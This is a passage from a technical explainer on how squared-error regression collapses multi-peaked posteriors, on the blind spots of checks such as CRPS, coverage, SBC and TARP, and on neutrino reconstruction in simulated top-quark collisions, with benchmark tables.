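The squared-error part of the loss doesn't rule out this solution, because every rule whose predictions have a flat histogram from −5 to 5 has a mean squared error of 16.67 here. One such rule answers +√x or −√x depending on whether the third decimal digit of x is even or odd, so it always gives a possible answer. Networks learn smooth functions more easily than ones that jump back and forth, so training would probably favor something like the smooth rule with the wrong answers.

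The penalty does less harm when m(x) contains more information. With the 90% instrument, the stretched predictions have the lowest squared error of any with a flat histogram. They are possible answers and have the correct sign 90% of the time. Blau and Michaeli also had some success with this approach when they trained a GAN to remove noise from the digit images, using squared error plus a penalty on the distribution of its outputs. As they increased the penalty, the digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. At one setting, the outputs had the same squared error as the most probable image, but their distribution was much closer to the real one.

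### Can a strong enough penalty close the gap?

Baattrup and colleagues write that penalties such as MMD "reduce but fail to eliminate the bias" of squared-error training. They argue that a penalty on the overall distribution can't correct the placement of individual predictions. The rule f(x) = 2√x − 5 supports this argument, but it also shows that a model can eliminate the bias in the histogram while its individual predictions remain wrong.

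Whether training would reach a perfect histogram depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the penalty for x = z² is λ times the squared Wasserstein distance between predictions and true values. The best histogram is then flat, but its width is only λ/(1 + λ) of the true width, which is 90% for λ = 9 and 99% for λ = 99. A gap remains at any finite λ, and the same is true if the squared MMD replaces the squared Wasserstein distance. This is because shrinking perfectly matched predictions by a tiny amount lowers the squared error in proportion to that amount, but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

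An unsquared penalty can keep the histogram of predictions from being too narrow. One such penalty is λ times the average absolute difference between the sorted predictions and the sorted true values. Moving a prediction a small distance d towards zero lowers its expected squared error by at most 10d, because no true value is beyond ±5. If λ is above 10, the increase in the penalty outweighs this gain, and the best histogram is exactly flat. But however strong it is, a penalty of this kind can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones with the same histogram.

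Comparing pairs (x, f) with pairs (x, z) would make that distinction, because an observation of 9 never occurs together with a z of 1. The GAN of Sagna and colleagues does this with a second network that scores each rainfall map together with the weather data. The squared-error part of the loss would normally penalize the GAN for giving different answers for the same weather, so they applied it to the average of eight draws, which reduces that penalty to one eighth.

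### When the new data are different

All these corrections rely on a distribution learned from past data, which may differ from the one a researcher wants to measure. Suppose a model is trained on the normal example, where z has variance 1, and then applied to data where z has variance 4. The new readings have variance 5. Posterior draws from the model then have variance 5/4 + ½ = 1.75, and predictions stretched by √2 have variance 2.5. Both are narrower than the true variance of 4, although both methods would have been exactly right for the original data.

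Sagna and colleagues found a smaller change of this kind. ERA5's rainfall was 89% of the satellite rainfall in the 2000 to 2018 seasons, but 91% in the 2021 to 2024 seasons. A standard correction fitted to the earlier seasons therefore made ERA5 slightly too wet in the later ones. Such changes are a greater concern in particle physics, because a new particle would appear as a bump that the simulated training data don't contain. Posterior draws based on those simulations would tend to flatten the bump wherever the measurements leave the answer uncertain.

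## Which checks expose the collapse, and what does each one miss?

A constant answer of 0 gets a lower RMSE than draws from the exact posterior, so Baattrup and colleagues propose three further checks. The first compares the histogram of a model's predictions with the histogram of the true values. The second, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), scores the whole predicted distribution for each case. The third, *coverage*, measures how often the true value falls inside the model's predicted region. All three need test cases with known true values.

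### Comparing the histograms

For this check, each model gives one prediction per case. A model that outputs a distribution gives one random posterior draw, because averaging many draws would bring the collapse back. The predictions and the true values go into the same bins, and the *chi-square* adds up the differences:

χ² = sum over bins of (predicted count − true count)² / true count

In the running example, 10,000 cases in 50 bins give about 200 true values per bin. If every prediction is 0, one bin receives all 10,000 and contributes 9,800²/200 = 480,200. The other 49 bins receive none and contribute 200 each, which brings the total to 490,000.

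With 1,000 cases, the same collapse would give a chi-square of only 49,000, so these values are comparable only between models tested on the same cases with the same bins.

### Scoring a whole distribution

CRPS starts from the cumulative distribution F(t), the predicted probability that z is at most t. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, the score is

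CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − step(t))² dt

where step(t) is 0 below the true value and 1 from the true value upwards. Lower is better.

Suppose x = 9 and the true value is +3. For the exact posterior, F is 0 below −3, ½ between −3 and 3, and 1 above 3. It differs from the step at 3 by ½ over a length of 6, so the score is 6 · (½)² = 1.5. For a model that predicts 0, F jumps from 0 to 1 at 0 and differs from the step by 1 over a length of 3, so the score is 3, which is the absolute error. CRPS equals the absolute error for any single-value prediction, so it puts point predictions and distributions on one scale.

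An equivalent formula uses two independent draws, X and X′, from the predicted distribution:

CRPS = average of |X − z| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

The first term penalizes draws that are far from the true value. The second term gives some credit for spread, which absolute error doesn't. This credit makes the score *strictly proper*, meaning that only the exact posterior achieves the lowest expected score.

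A bell curve has its own formula, which *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) reproduces. When the true value is exactly one standard deviation from the centre, the formula gives 0.602 times the standard deviation. The best single bell curve for x = 9 is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, so the true value is always in that position and the score is 1.81. Since √x averages 2.5 over the dataset, the other averages follow directly:

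| Prediction | CRPS for x = 9 | Average over all x |
|---|---|---|
| +√x and −√x with equal probability | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| One bell curve with standard deviation √x | 1.81 | 1.51 |
| Any number from −5 to 5, ignoring x | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| Always 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Always +√x | 3 on average | 2.5 |

The last two rows tie because CRPS equals absolute error when the prediction is a single value. It penalizes a model for giving only one answer, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether that answer is possible.

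### Does the true value fall where the model expects it?

A coverage check counts how often the true z falls inside a region to which the model assigns a given probability, such as 90%. Repeating this for every probability from 0 to 100% gives a curve. If the 90% regions contain z only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident.

A single predicted value comes with no region, so checking coverage requires adding a fixed margin. The region 0 ± 4.5 contains the true value 90% of the time, but it also spans 90% of the possible range, so a region's width matters as well as its coverage.

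The single bell curve fails this check. For x = 9, its central 50% region (−2.02 to 2.02) never contains the true value, while its 90% region (−4.93 to 4.93) always does.

Baattrup and colleagues used a *conformal* version of the check, which adjusts the regions first. They set aside 1,000 test cases and calculated the negative log-likelihood of each true value under the model, which is higher when the model gives that value a lower probability density. For a 90% region, they found the threshold that about 90% of these cases stayed below. The region for a new x then consists of every z whose negative log-likelihood is below that threshold.

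The adjustment guarantees about 90% coverage on average for any model, good or bad, as long as the new cases come from the same source. This makes regions from different models comparable, but it also makes passing the coverage check weak evidence that a model is good.

For the single bell curve, the adjusted regions contain the true value in every case with x below 20.25 and in no case above it, yet they satisfy the guarantee because their average coverage is exactly 90%. The curve's negative log-likelihood is ln σ + z²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where σ is √x. The true value is always one σ from 0, so the second term is always ½ and the negative log-likelihood depends only on x. It stays below the 90% level as long as √x is below 4.5, which means x is below 20.25.

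### The synthetic benchmark

Baattrup and colleagues applied the checks to the noisy version of the running example, x = z² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained each model on 50,000 cases and tested it on 10,000, with five random seeds. All the models except the normalizing flow used the same small network and differed only in their output and loss. One of them, a regression with an error bar, predicted the centre and width of a single bell curve. They computed the CRPS from 500 draws per case.

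| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error regression | 2.88 | 2.49 | 434,000 |
| Regression with an MMD penalty | 2.96 | 2.59 | 28,300 |
| One bell curve | 4.05 | 1.51 | 5,400 |
| MDN with two bell curves | 4.06 | 1.29 | 61 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.09 | 1.29 | 53 |
| Average of 500 flow draws | 2.88 | 2.49 | 182,000 |

The first column ranks the models almost in reverse order of the other two. The three models that output distributions have RMSEs close to √2 times the regression's, as expected from the rule for posterior draws. RMSE can't distinguish the single bell curve from the flow, because both have the right mean and variance for each x.

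The measured CRPS values match the hand calculations. The regression scores 2.49, as a constant prediction of 0 should, and the bell curve scores 1.51, as the best single bell curve should. The flow and the MDN score slightly above 1.25 because noise gives each peak some width, which raises the best possible score by about 0.04.

The regression's chi-square is a little below 490,000. That could happen if the bin with the predictions held about 225 true values instead of 200, or if some predictions fell into the next bin, since 0 is on the border between two bins.

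The averaged flow scores better than the regression on chi-square only because its averages still scatter randomly around 0. For x = 9, an average of 500 draws typically misses 0 by 3/√500, or 0.13. Over the whole dataset, about 44% of the averages should land in each of the two bins next to 0, which gives a chi-square of about 186,000, close to the measured value. The averaged flow's CRPS is the same as the regression's.

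The MMD penalty cut the chi-square to about a fifteenth of its previous value but made both other scores worse. The RMSE shows how much the penalty widened the histogram. The squared error rose from 8.28 to 8.75, and since m(x) is 0, the extra 0.47 is the average square of the predictions. The predictions were typically about 0.7 from 0, compared with 2.9 for the true values, so the penalty had moved them only about a quarter of the way out. It also moved many of them in the wrong direction, because it had no information about the sign of z.

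Adding an error bar alone doesn't fix the collapse either. Draws from the single bell curve are too common near 0 and too rare towards the edges, and without noise about 9% of them would fall outside the possible range. Conformal coverage doesn't reveal this flaw. The average gap between the stated and actual rates was 0.006 for this model, 0.011 for the MDN and 0.012 for the flow. These figures don't distinguish the models, because with 1,000 cases for the adjustment and 9,000 for the test, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.01.

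When Baattrup and colleagues looked at the regions more closely, they found that the bell curve's 90% regions took up more than half of the range from −5 to 5, while those of the MDN and the flow were a few times narrower. The bell curve's regions also covered the true value too often for small x and too rarely for large x, as in the calculation without noise. The flow and the MDN showed the opposite pattern, but only slightly.

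### Draws that ignore the observation

Suppose a model ignores x and draws each output uniformly between −5 and 5. Its outputs have a flat histogram, like the true values. Its 90% region could be −4.5 to 4.5, which contains the true value 90% of the time. It therefore passes both the histogram and coverage checks, although it has learned nothing about any individual case.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model that always outputs the prior passes the usual coverage check, which uses the region where the predicted density is highest. The model's 90% region is the same for every x and contains 90% of the prior's probability. The true values follow the prior, so 90% of them fall in that region.

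Of the three checks, only CRPS penalizes these draws, which score 1.67 compared with 1.25 for the exact posterior. But 1.67 is still much better than the 2.5 of the squared-error model, which also effectively ignores x. A CRPS is therefore hard to interpret without a reference. The prior's score is easy to compute, using a random sample of the true values as the prediction for every case.

This failure can occur in practice. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tests a method whose settings pull its posteriors towards the prior. On one task, the method's calibration plots were nearly flat, which normally indicates a good model, but the paper attributes the flatness to that pull.

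### What chi-square should a correct model have?

Baattrup and colleagues state that a correct model's expected chi-square is the number of bins minus one, which is 49 here, and rank models by how close they come to it. That value is right for comparing random counts with fixed expected counts. In this check, however, the true counts are also random, and each draw comes from the same x as the corresponding true value.

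For one bin and one case, let q be the posterior probability that z is in the bin. The true value and the draw are each in the bin with probability q, independently. The draw's count minus the true count is then +1 or −1, each with probability q(1 − q), and otherwise 0. This difference averages zero, and its square averages 2q(1 − q).

Over N cases, these squares add up to N · 2 · E[q(1 − q)], where E is the average over all observations. The true count in the bin is about N · p, where p is the overall share of true values there. Dividing one by the other and adding up the bins gives

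expected chi-square ≈ sum over bins of 2 · E[q(1 − q)] / p

If x determines the bin exactly, q is always 0 or 1 and the sum is 0. If x gives no information about the bin, q equals p and the sum is 2(B − 1) for B bins. For x = z² without noise, q is ½ for the two bins that could contain z and 0 for all others. A given bin is one of those two in a fraction 2p of cases, so E[q(1 − q)] is 2p · ¼ = p/2. Each bin then contributes 1, and the sum is B.

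| What x reveals about z | Expected chi-square with 50 bins |
|---|---|
| The exact bin | 0 |
| Everything but the sign | 50 |
| Everything but the sign, with noise of 0.5 | about 77 |
| Nothing | 98 |

So 49 is nearly right without noise, but only by coincidence. In the benchmark, the noise spreads each peak over neighbouring bins and raises the expected value to about 77. The flow's 53 and the MDN's 61 are both below that, possibly by chance, since single results vary by about 17 and the five runs appear to share one set of test cases. Being closer to 49 doesn't make the flow better than the MDN.

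The correction makes no difference to the regression's 434,000. It matters when comparing good models, or when a correct model scores 90 and is mistaken for a flawed one. You can find the reference without knowing the posterior by taking a second draw for each case and using it in place of the true value. If the model is correct, the chi-square between the two sets of draws should be about the same as that between the draws and the true values.

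### What CRPS misses

CRPS increases very little when a small share of a model's draws are impossible answers. Suppose a flow is correct for x = 9 except that a share m of its draws is spread evenly between −3 and 3, like the bridge between peaks described earlier. The expected CRPS of any prediction equals the exact posterior's expected CRPS plus the integral of the squared difference between the cumulative distributions of the prediction and the posterior. Here the difference at t is m · t/6, so the increase is m²/2. If 23% of the draws are in the gap, the score rises only from 1.5 to 1.526.

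The chi-square is more sensitive in this case. If the same share m of draws is in the gap for every x, the chi-square rises by about N · m². For 10,000 cases, that is an obvious rise of 530 when m is 23%, but a rise of only 5, well within chance variation, when m is 2.3%. Running the draws through the forward model would immediately reveal the ones in the gap.

The negative log-likelihood also penalizes the gap more, by 0.26 when 23% of the draws are there. It is strictly proper too, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. They recommend choosing a score that suits the application.

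A second weakness appears when the hidden quantity has several components. In the earlier example of two identical objects, the positions are either (1, 3) or (3, 1). A model that draws each position separately would also produce (1, 1) and (3, 3), which are impossible. But each position on its own is still 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its histogram is correct and its CRPS is 0.5, the same as for the correct model.

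The *energy score* extends CRPS to several components by replacing the absolute differences with distances:

energy score = average of ‖X − z‖ − ½ · average of ‖X − X′‖

The energy score is 0.71 for the correct model, 0.85 for the model that draws the positions separately and 1.41 for the collapsed answer (2, 2). *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes that this score is strictly proper, but that comparing every pair of draws takes time proportional to the square of the number of draws.

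Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects such errors. In 2013, Pinson and Tastu tested it on forecasts with the wrong correlation between variables and concluded that it distinguishes them poorly. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeats the experiment and finds the same pattern in the energy score, while the *variogram score*, which compares the differences between pairs of components, changed by about 25% in one setting. The paper still concludes that the energy score detects errors comparably well overall, including errors in how variables depend on each other. Baattrup and colleagues use single-variable CRPS and recommend the energy score when the joint distribution matters.

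### Ranking the true value among the draws

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method, SBC, that is related to the coverage check but more detailed. SBC draws a true z from the prior, simulates an observation from it, and takes, say, 99 posterior samples for that observation. The rank of the true z is the number of samples below it, from 0 to 99. Repeating this for many values of z gives a histogram of ranks.

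If the model is correct, every rank is equally likely, because the true value is one more draw from the same posterior. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes this as a guessing game in which someone hides the true value among a perfect model's draws, and nobody can pick it out better than by chance.

The histogram's shape gives a clue to what is wrong. A U shape means the model's posteriors are too narrow on average, because the true value is too often above or below nearly all the draws. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a slope means the draws are too high or too low.

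A constant answer of 0 puts every rank at 0 or 99, which gives an extreme U. The single bell curve passed the conformal check but also fails here, because the true values are always one standard deviation from its centre. Except at small x, the ranks therefore cluster around 16 and 84. A model with only the positive peak gives a rank of 0 whenever z is negative, which is half the time.

SBC can also catch errors that the histogram check misses. The rule f(x) = 2√x − 5 from the previous section has a flat histogram, but because it predicts a single value for each x, its SBC ranks are all 0 or 99. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that errors can pass SBC and fail the histogram check, though they consider these cases mostly contrived.

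However, a model that only draws from the prior still passes SBC. In the previous section's normal example, where z and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, the true value tends to rank high among prior draws when the reading is high and low when it is low, but the ranks are exactly uniform when pooled over all readings. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as an example of the general problem that errors at different observations can cancel. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software library for such models, advises always adding a test of how informative the posteriors are.

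Modrák and colleagues repair SBC by ranking a quantity that depends on both z and x, instead of z itself. They recommend the likelihood, p(x | z). For x near 9, the true z always squares to roughly the right value, but few prior draws from −5 to 5 do. Typically only about 2 of 99 prior draws would have a higher likelihood than the true z, so the ranks would cluster at one end.

One test used a problem with two unknown means and three data points. When the model returned the prior, the ranks of the means looked fine, but the ranks of the likelihood were clearly wrong after a handful of simulations. When the model ignored only one of the three points, the likelihood took about 20 simulations to reveal the error. When it ignored one of 20 points, the joint likelihood showed little sign of the error even after 1,000 simulations, though the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed it fairly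 quickly. The likelihood also exposed a model with the right distribution for each mean but the wrong correlation between them.

Many simulators can't calculate a likelihood. In the running example, ranking |z² − x| serves the same purpose. This is the distance between the observation and the noiseless output for z.

### Measuring distances from a reference point

SBC ranks one number at a time, so it is awkward for an image with thousands of pixels. Lemos and colleagues proposed *Tests of Accuracy with Random Points* (TARP) for such problems. The test picks a reference point in the space of possible answers and calculates the share of the model's draws that are closer to that point than the true value is. For a correct model, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The test needs only draws, not densities, so it works for GANs and diffusion models. Lemos and colleagues applied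 it to the task of recovering the 256 pixel values of a distant galaxy's image from a simulated image distorted by a nearer galaxy's gravity. The test detected a slightly biased diffusion sampler.

They also prove that a model that passes for every way of choosing r based on x must be the exact posterior, provided the densities are continuous. The proof doesn't hold if r is chosen independently of x. Prior draws then pass, because they and the true values have the same distribution of distances from r.

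If r is √x instead, prior draws fail the check. For x = 9, r is 3. When the true value is +3, almost no draws are closer to r. When it is −3, the 80% of draws between −3 and 5 are closer. The shares therefore cluster at 0 and 0.8. Lemos and colleagues confirmed this on a similar problem with normal distributions. Prior draws passed perfectly with random reference points but failed with points placed near the first data value.

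A poor choice of r can hide other errors. With r = 0, a model that has only the positive peak passes, because +3 and −3 are the same distance from 0. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) therefore treats r as an explicit function of the observation. It gives conditions under which only the true posterior passes and turns the test into a training loss.

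The two tests can also disagree. In *VROOM-SBI* (2026), which analyses polarised radio signals, most parameters failed SBC while the TARP curves looked nearly perfect. The paper relies on TARP because it tests the parameters jointly. But exact posterior draws would fail SBC only by chance, so repeated failures suggest errors in the estimated posteriors for individual parameters, though possibly small ones.

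### Coverage at one true value

All of these tests average over the prior, but an experiment often has only one true value to find. In the normal example, the 90% intervals of the exact posterior contain the true value 90% of the time overall, but 98% of the time when z is 0 and only 63% of the time when z is 2, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0.

Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, studied this problem in cosmology. They estimated a number that measures how far the density variations in the early universe departed from a bell curve. Their neural method passed SBC and TARP over a range of true values. They also ran it on many simulations in which the true value was 0 and compared it with a conventional method. The averages agreed well, but the widths agreed less well from one simulation to the next. When the network received two kinds of measurement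 together, its posteriors were often too wide, and sometimes wider than with either kind alone.

Even an exact posterior's coverage can vary with the true value, so a difference at one true value doesn't prove that a model is wrong. The last result is stronger evidence of a problem, because extra data should narrow the posterior on average.

### A population the model hasn't seen

Every check so far uses test cases from the same prior as the training data, so a model can pass all these checks and still give the wrong histogram for a new population.

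The error can shift the histogram as well as change its width. Suppose someone applies a perfect model of the normal example to a population in which z is centred on 1 instead of 0, with the same variance. The readings are then centred on 1 with variance 2. Each posterior is centred on x/2, so the pooled draws are centred on 0.5, halfway between the old population and the new one. Their variance is 2/4 + ½ = 1, so the histogram still has the correct width.

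SBC can't detect a poorly chosen prior. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) explains that SBC draws its test values from the model's own prior and never uses the recorded data, so the ranks are uniform whatever that prior is. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* makes a similar point about errors in the simulator. Babyale and Mead compared training distributions on three inverse problems, including one that maps the ground between two wells from seismic travel times, and found that neither a more flexible network nor an added physics-based loss term could fully make up for a poorly chosen distribution.

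The readings can reveal the problem. Under the model they should be centred on 0, and with 10,000 readings a centre of 1 would be unmistakable. Retraining with the pooled draws as the new prior would move the centre of the next pooled draws to 0.75, and repeating this would move it to 0.875, approaching the correct value of 1.

This works only for differences that affect the readings. In the running example, suppose two thirds of the numbers in the new population are positive, instead of half. The squares have the same distribution as before, so the observations don't reveal the change. The model's draws would still be half positive, and retraining on them wouldn't change that. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* proves more generally that repeated updating on new measurements never changes what a learned prior implies about the part the instrument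 can't measure.

Only cases whose true value is known from another source can settle it. With about 36 known signs, a share of two thirds would be two standard errors away from one half.

### In what order should one run the checks?

*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, distinguishes global checks, which average over observations, from local ones, which test a single observation. Since the global checks have different blind spots, it makes sense to begin with those that catch the crudest failures:

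1. Plot the draws for a few dozen observations and put them through the forward model. This reveals a collapse to the average, and also a bridge between peaks that CRPS would hardly register. It doesn't work for averages that reproduce the observation, as they do when the forward model is linear.
2. Calculate the CRPS, and compare it with the score of the prior. A model that ignores x can pass the histogram and coverage checks, so their results mean little until the model has clearly beaten the prior. If several components matter together, add the energy score.
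3. Run SBC on each component and on at least one quantity that depends on x, or run TARP with reference points chosen from x. Report coverage separately for different ranges of x, along with the width of the regions.
4. Compare the histograms, using one draw per case for the model and a second set of draws to find the chi-square to expect.
5. Before using the model on real data, compare the real observations with the simulated ones.

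Neither SBC nor TARP can guarantee that the posterior for a particular observation is correct, so a decision that depends on one observation also requires a local check. *GenSBI* includes one that uses a classifier.

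## What did the checks show in simulated particle collisions?

Baattrup and colleagues also ran their checks on reconstructing pairs of top quarks, a problem in particle physics. Nobody has a formula for the exact posterior, so the only reference is the true value the simulator recorded for each collision.

### Two neutrinos that leave no trace

The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle. Proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider can produce a top quark together with its antiparticle, the antitop quark. Each decays into a bottom quark and a W boson. In the collisions considered here, each W boson decays into a neutrino and a charged lepton, either an electron or a muon. The detector registers the two charged leptons and a *jet*, or narrow spray of particles, from each bottom quark, but it does not detect the neutrinos.

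The two neutrinos' momenta have three components each, so there are six unknowns. The protons have almost no sideways momentum before they collide, so the sideways momenta of everything that comes out must add up to nearly zero. The neutrinos' combined sideways momentum is therefore whatever is needed to balance that of the visible particles. This gives the two sideways components of the neutrinos' total momentum, but not how that total is split between them. If the total in one sideways direction is 50 GeV (a unit physicists use for energy, mass and momentum), the neutrinos could have 20 and 30 GeV, or 80 and −30. There is no equivalent measurement along the beam.

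The known masses of the two W bosons and the two top quarks give four more equations, so there are as many equations as unknowns. But the equations are nonlinear, and up to four pairs of neutrino momenta can satisfy them. The detector data also don't show which jet came from the top quark and which from the antitop. Errors in the measured momenta can leave the equations with no solution.

### What physicists do with the histogram

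Physicists use the momenta of the two quarks to calculate quantities such as the mass of the pair, which is its total energy measured by someone moving along with it. A heavy new particle that decays into top quarks would add a bump to the histogram of this mass. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's large detectors, looked for such particles in *Search for heavy resonances decaying to a top quark-antiquark pair* (2025), using collisions with two leptons. A model that makes the histogram too narrow moves collisions out of the tail, where a heavy particle would appear.

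However, physicists usually correct a reconstructed histogram before interpreting it. In this step, called *unfolding*, they use simulations to find out how often a true value from one bin ends up in another, and adjust the histogram accordingly. CMS did this in *Measurement of the dineutrino system kinematic variables* (2025), which studied the two neutrinos' combined momentum.

Unfolding can repair some collapsed histograms. With the 90% sign instrument from earlier, a true value of 3 gives a prediction of 2.4 nine times out of ten, and unfolding can correct for this. Without the instrument, every prediction is 0 whatever the true value, so unfolding cannot recover the true histogram. Posterior draws would still let a physicist recover how many true values are 3 away from zero, though not how many are positive.

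### From equations to neural networks

The traditional methods solve the equations and choose one solution. In *ν²-Flows* (2023), Raine, Leigh and colleagues tested two of these methods on simulated collisions. One found no valid solution in about 5% of cases, and the other found none in 22%. Both overestimated the neutrinos' sideways momenta and too often predicted that the two neutrinos flew in opposite directions.

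Raine and colleagues instead use a normalizing flow that draws all six momentum components at once and always gives an answer. After unfolding, its statistical uncertainties were typically 1.5 to 2 times smaller than those of the better traditional method and up to four times smaller than those of the other. They also removed the flow and trained the rest of the network to predict the momenta directly. The results were much worse, with strong biases in the histograms of all the neutrino quantities.

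CMS has also developed a direct regression, a transformer that estimates the momenta of both top quarks. Yao Yao presented it at a 2025 seminar of the LPC, a physics centre at Fermilab. Its resolution, or typical error, was on average 30% better than that of the usual equation-solving method. Resolution is a point metric, and the earlier √2 rule suggests interpreting this improvement with caution. If the solver's answers behaved like posterior draws, replacing them with the posterior mean would lower the RMSE by 29%, even if the transformer extracted no more information from each collision than the solver did.

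### The benchmark

Baattrup and colleagues compared both approaches on the public dataset that Raine and colleagues created, which contains about 950,000 simulated collisions by their count. They tested an equation solver, two transformers and two flows. When the solver found several solutions, it kept the one that put the pair's mass closest to twice the top quark's mass. One transformer used squared error alone, and the other added an MMD penalty on the histograms of two quantities. The *discrete flow* was a normalizing flow modelled on ν²-Flows, and the *continuous flow* used flow matching. They drew 500 samples per collision from each flow.

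The solver found no solution in about 10% of collisions. The comparison excludes these collisions for every method, which may favour the solver.

The main test quantity is the angle between a lepton and the antitop quark, viewed along the beam and measured in a frame that moves with the top-antitop pair. It is sensitive to how the spins of the two quarks are related, and its posterior often has two peaks.

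| Method | RMSE (radians) | CRPS | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | 1.740 | 1.036 | 462 |
| Transformer, squared error | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 |
| Transformer with MMD penalty | 1.517 | 0.950 | 11,015 |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 |
| Discrete flow, average of 500 draws | 1.264 | 0.870 | 31,950 |
| Continuous flow, average of 500 draws | 1.277 | 0.902 | 35,801 |

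RMSE again ranks the methods in almost the reverse order of their histogram quality. The squared-error transformer has a lower RMSE than a single draw from either flow, but a far worse chi-square. Averaging the discrete flow's draws gives the lowest RMSE in the table but makes the flow's histogram about 120 times worse.

Absolute error would give a similar ranking. For a correct model, the expected absolute error of one draw is twice the CRPS. For the discrete flow, that would be about 1.10, which is higher than the transformer's 0.943 and the solver's 1.036.

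Dividing each chi-square by the number of collisions and taking the square root gives the typical relative error in a bin's height. The dataset has 80,000 test collisions, of which about 72,000 would remain after removing those without a solution. Assuming that count, the squared-error transformer's bins are typically off by 45%, the solver's by 8% and the discrete flow's by 6%.

Baattrup and colleagues give 99 as the ideal chi-square, but as explained earlier, an exact model could score anywhere from 0 to about 198, depending on how much information the observation contains about the angle. The discrete flow's 262 is further above this range than chance would easily explain, so its histogram still differs from the truth. The continuous flow's 224 is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because random variation could raise a score from 198 to 224. However, 198 applies only if the observation contains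 no information about the angle, and here it does contain some.

*Applying Normalizing Flows for spin correlations reconstruction* (2025) describes a similar reversal in an earlier study of a different collision process, which produces single top quarks together with a hypothetical particle linked to dark matter. Ordinary networks could reach a lower absolute error on the momenta, but normalizing flows matched the histogram of an angular quantity about ten times better.

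### Does the angle itself create some of the ambiguity?

The benchmark defines the angle as the absolute difference between two directions around the beam. If one direction is at 1° and the other at 359°, this difference is 358°, although they are only 2° apart. The usual remedy is to subtract any difference above 180° from 360°, so that no angle exceeds 180°, or 3.14 radians.

The reported errors suggest that Baattrup and colleagues did not fold the angle. Folding would cap each error at 3.14 radians (180°), so the mean squared error could be at most 3.14 times the mean absolute error. For the solver, that limit is 3.25, and its mean squared error is close to it at 3.03. If the angle had been folded, nearly all of the solver's total error would have to come from misses close to 180°, which is implausible.

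Without folding, a small uncertainty about one direction can produce two peaks, one near 0° and one near 360°, whose average points the opposite way. The squared-error model's answer is still wrong for the angle as defined. But some of the gap between the transformers and the flows may come from defining the angle this way rather than from the missing neutrinos, and folding the angle would remove that part.

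### Averaging the angle or the momenta?

In the synthetic benchmark, the averaged flow draws and the squared-error network had almost the same RMSE, because both approximated m(x). In the simulated collisions, the averaged draws have a much lower RMSE than the transformer, at 1.264 compared with 1.506. The transformer was trained to predict the quarks' momenta rather than the angle. Its predictions tend towards the average momenta, and the angle is calculated from that average. For the flows, Baattrup and colleagues calculated the angle for each draw and then averaged the angles.

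The order of averaging and applying the formula matters whenever the formula isn't linear. For x = 9 in the running example, squaring the average of z gives 0, but the average of z² is 9. This difference is called the *Jensen gap*, after Jensen's inequality.

Averaging can make a quantity too small or too large. Suppose the pair's sideways momentum is equally likely to be 40 GeV to the left or 40 GeV to the right. Its size is 40 GeV either way, but the size of the average momentum is 0. Now suppose the pair has an energy of 500 GeV and is equally likely to have a momentum of 300 GeV in either direction along the beam. Its mass is √(500² − 300²) = 400 GeV in both cases. The average has an energy of 500 GeV and no momentum, which gives a mass of 500 GeV.

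In these examples, the size and the mass each have only one possible value, but the regression still gets them wrong. A squared-error network therefore has the lowest possible RMSE only for the quantities it was trained to predict. For anything calculated from those quantities, a flow can have a better posterior and, after averaging, a lower RMSE.

The benchmark shows this for all four quantities tested. The spin variable is the cosine of the angle between the two leptons, each measured in the rest frame of the quark it came from. The flow in this table is the discrete one:

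| RMSE | Solver | Squared-error transformer | Flow, average of 500 draws | Flow, one draw | √2 × flow average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's sideways momentum (GeV) | 34.2 | 37.0 | 26.0 | 38.6 | 36.8 |
| Pair's mass (GeV) | 116.6 | 95.2 | 82.3 | 148.2 | 116.4 |
| Spin variable | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.323 | 0.455 | 0.457 |
| Angle (radians) | 1.740 | 1.506 | 1.264 | 1.780 | 1.788 |

The Jensen gap may not account for the whole difference. The transformer and the flow were different networks, and one may have learned more than the other. Averaging the flow's momenta before calculating the angle would separate the two effects, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

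The solver has a lower RMSE than the squared-error transformer for the pair's sideways momentum. This quantity is the sum of the leptons' and jets' sideways momenta and the measured shortfall, so it doesn't depend on how the neutrinos share the shortfall or which jet belongs to which quark. All of the solver's solutions for a given collision therefore agree on it, apart from measurement error. Nothing guarantees that the transformer's prediction matches this sum, because its training loss concerns the individual quarks.

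### Where the √2 rule fails

The last two columns of the table should match for a correct model. They agree closely for the angle and the spin variable, and to within 5% for the sideways momentum. For the mass, a single draw has an RMSE of 148 GeV instead of the expected 116 GeV.

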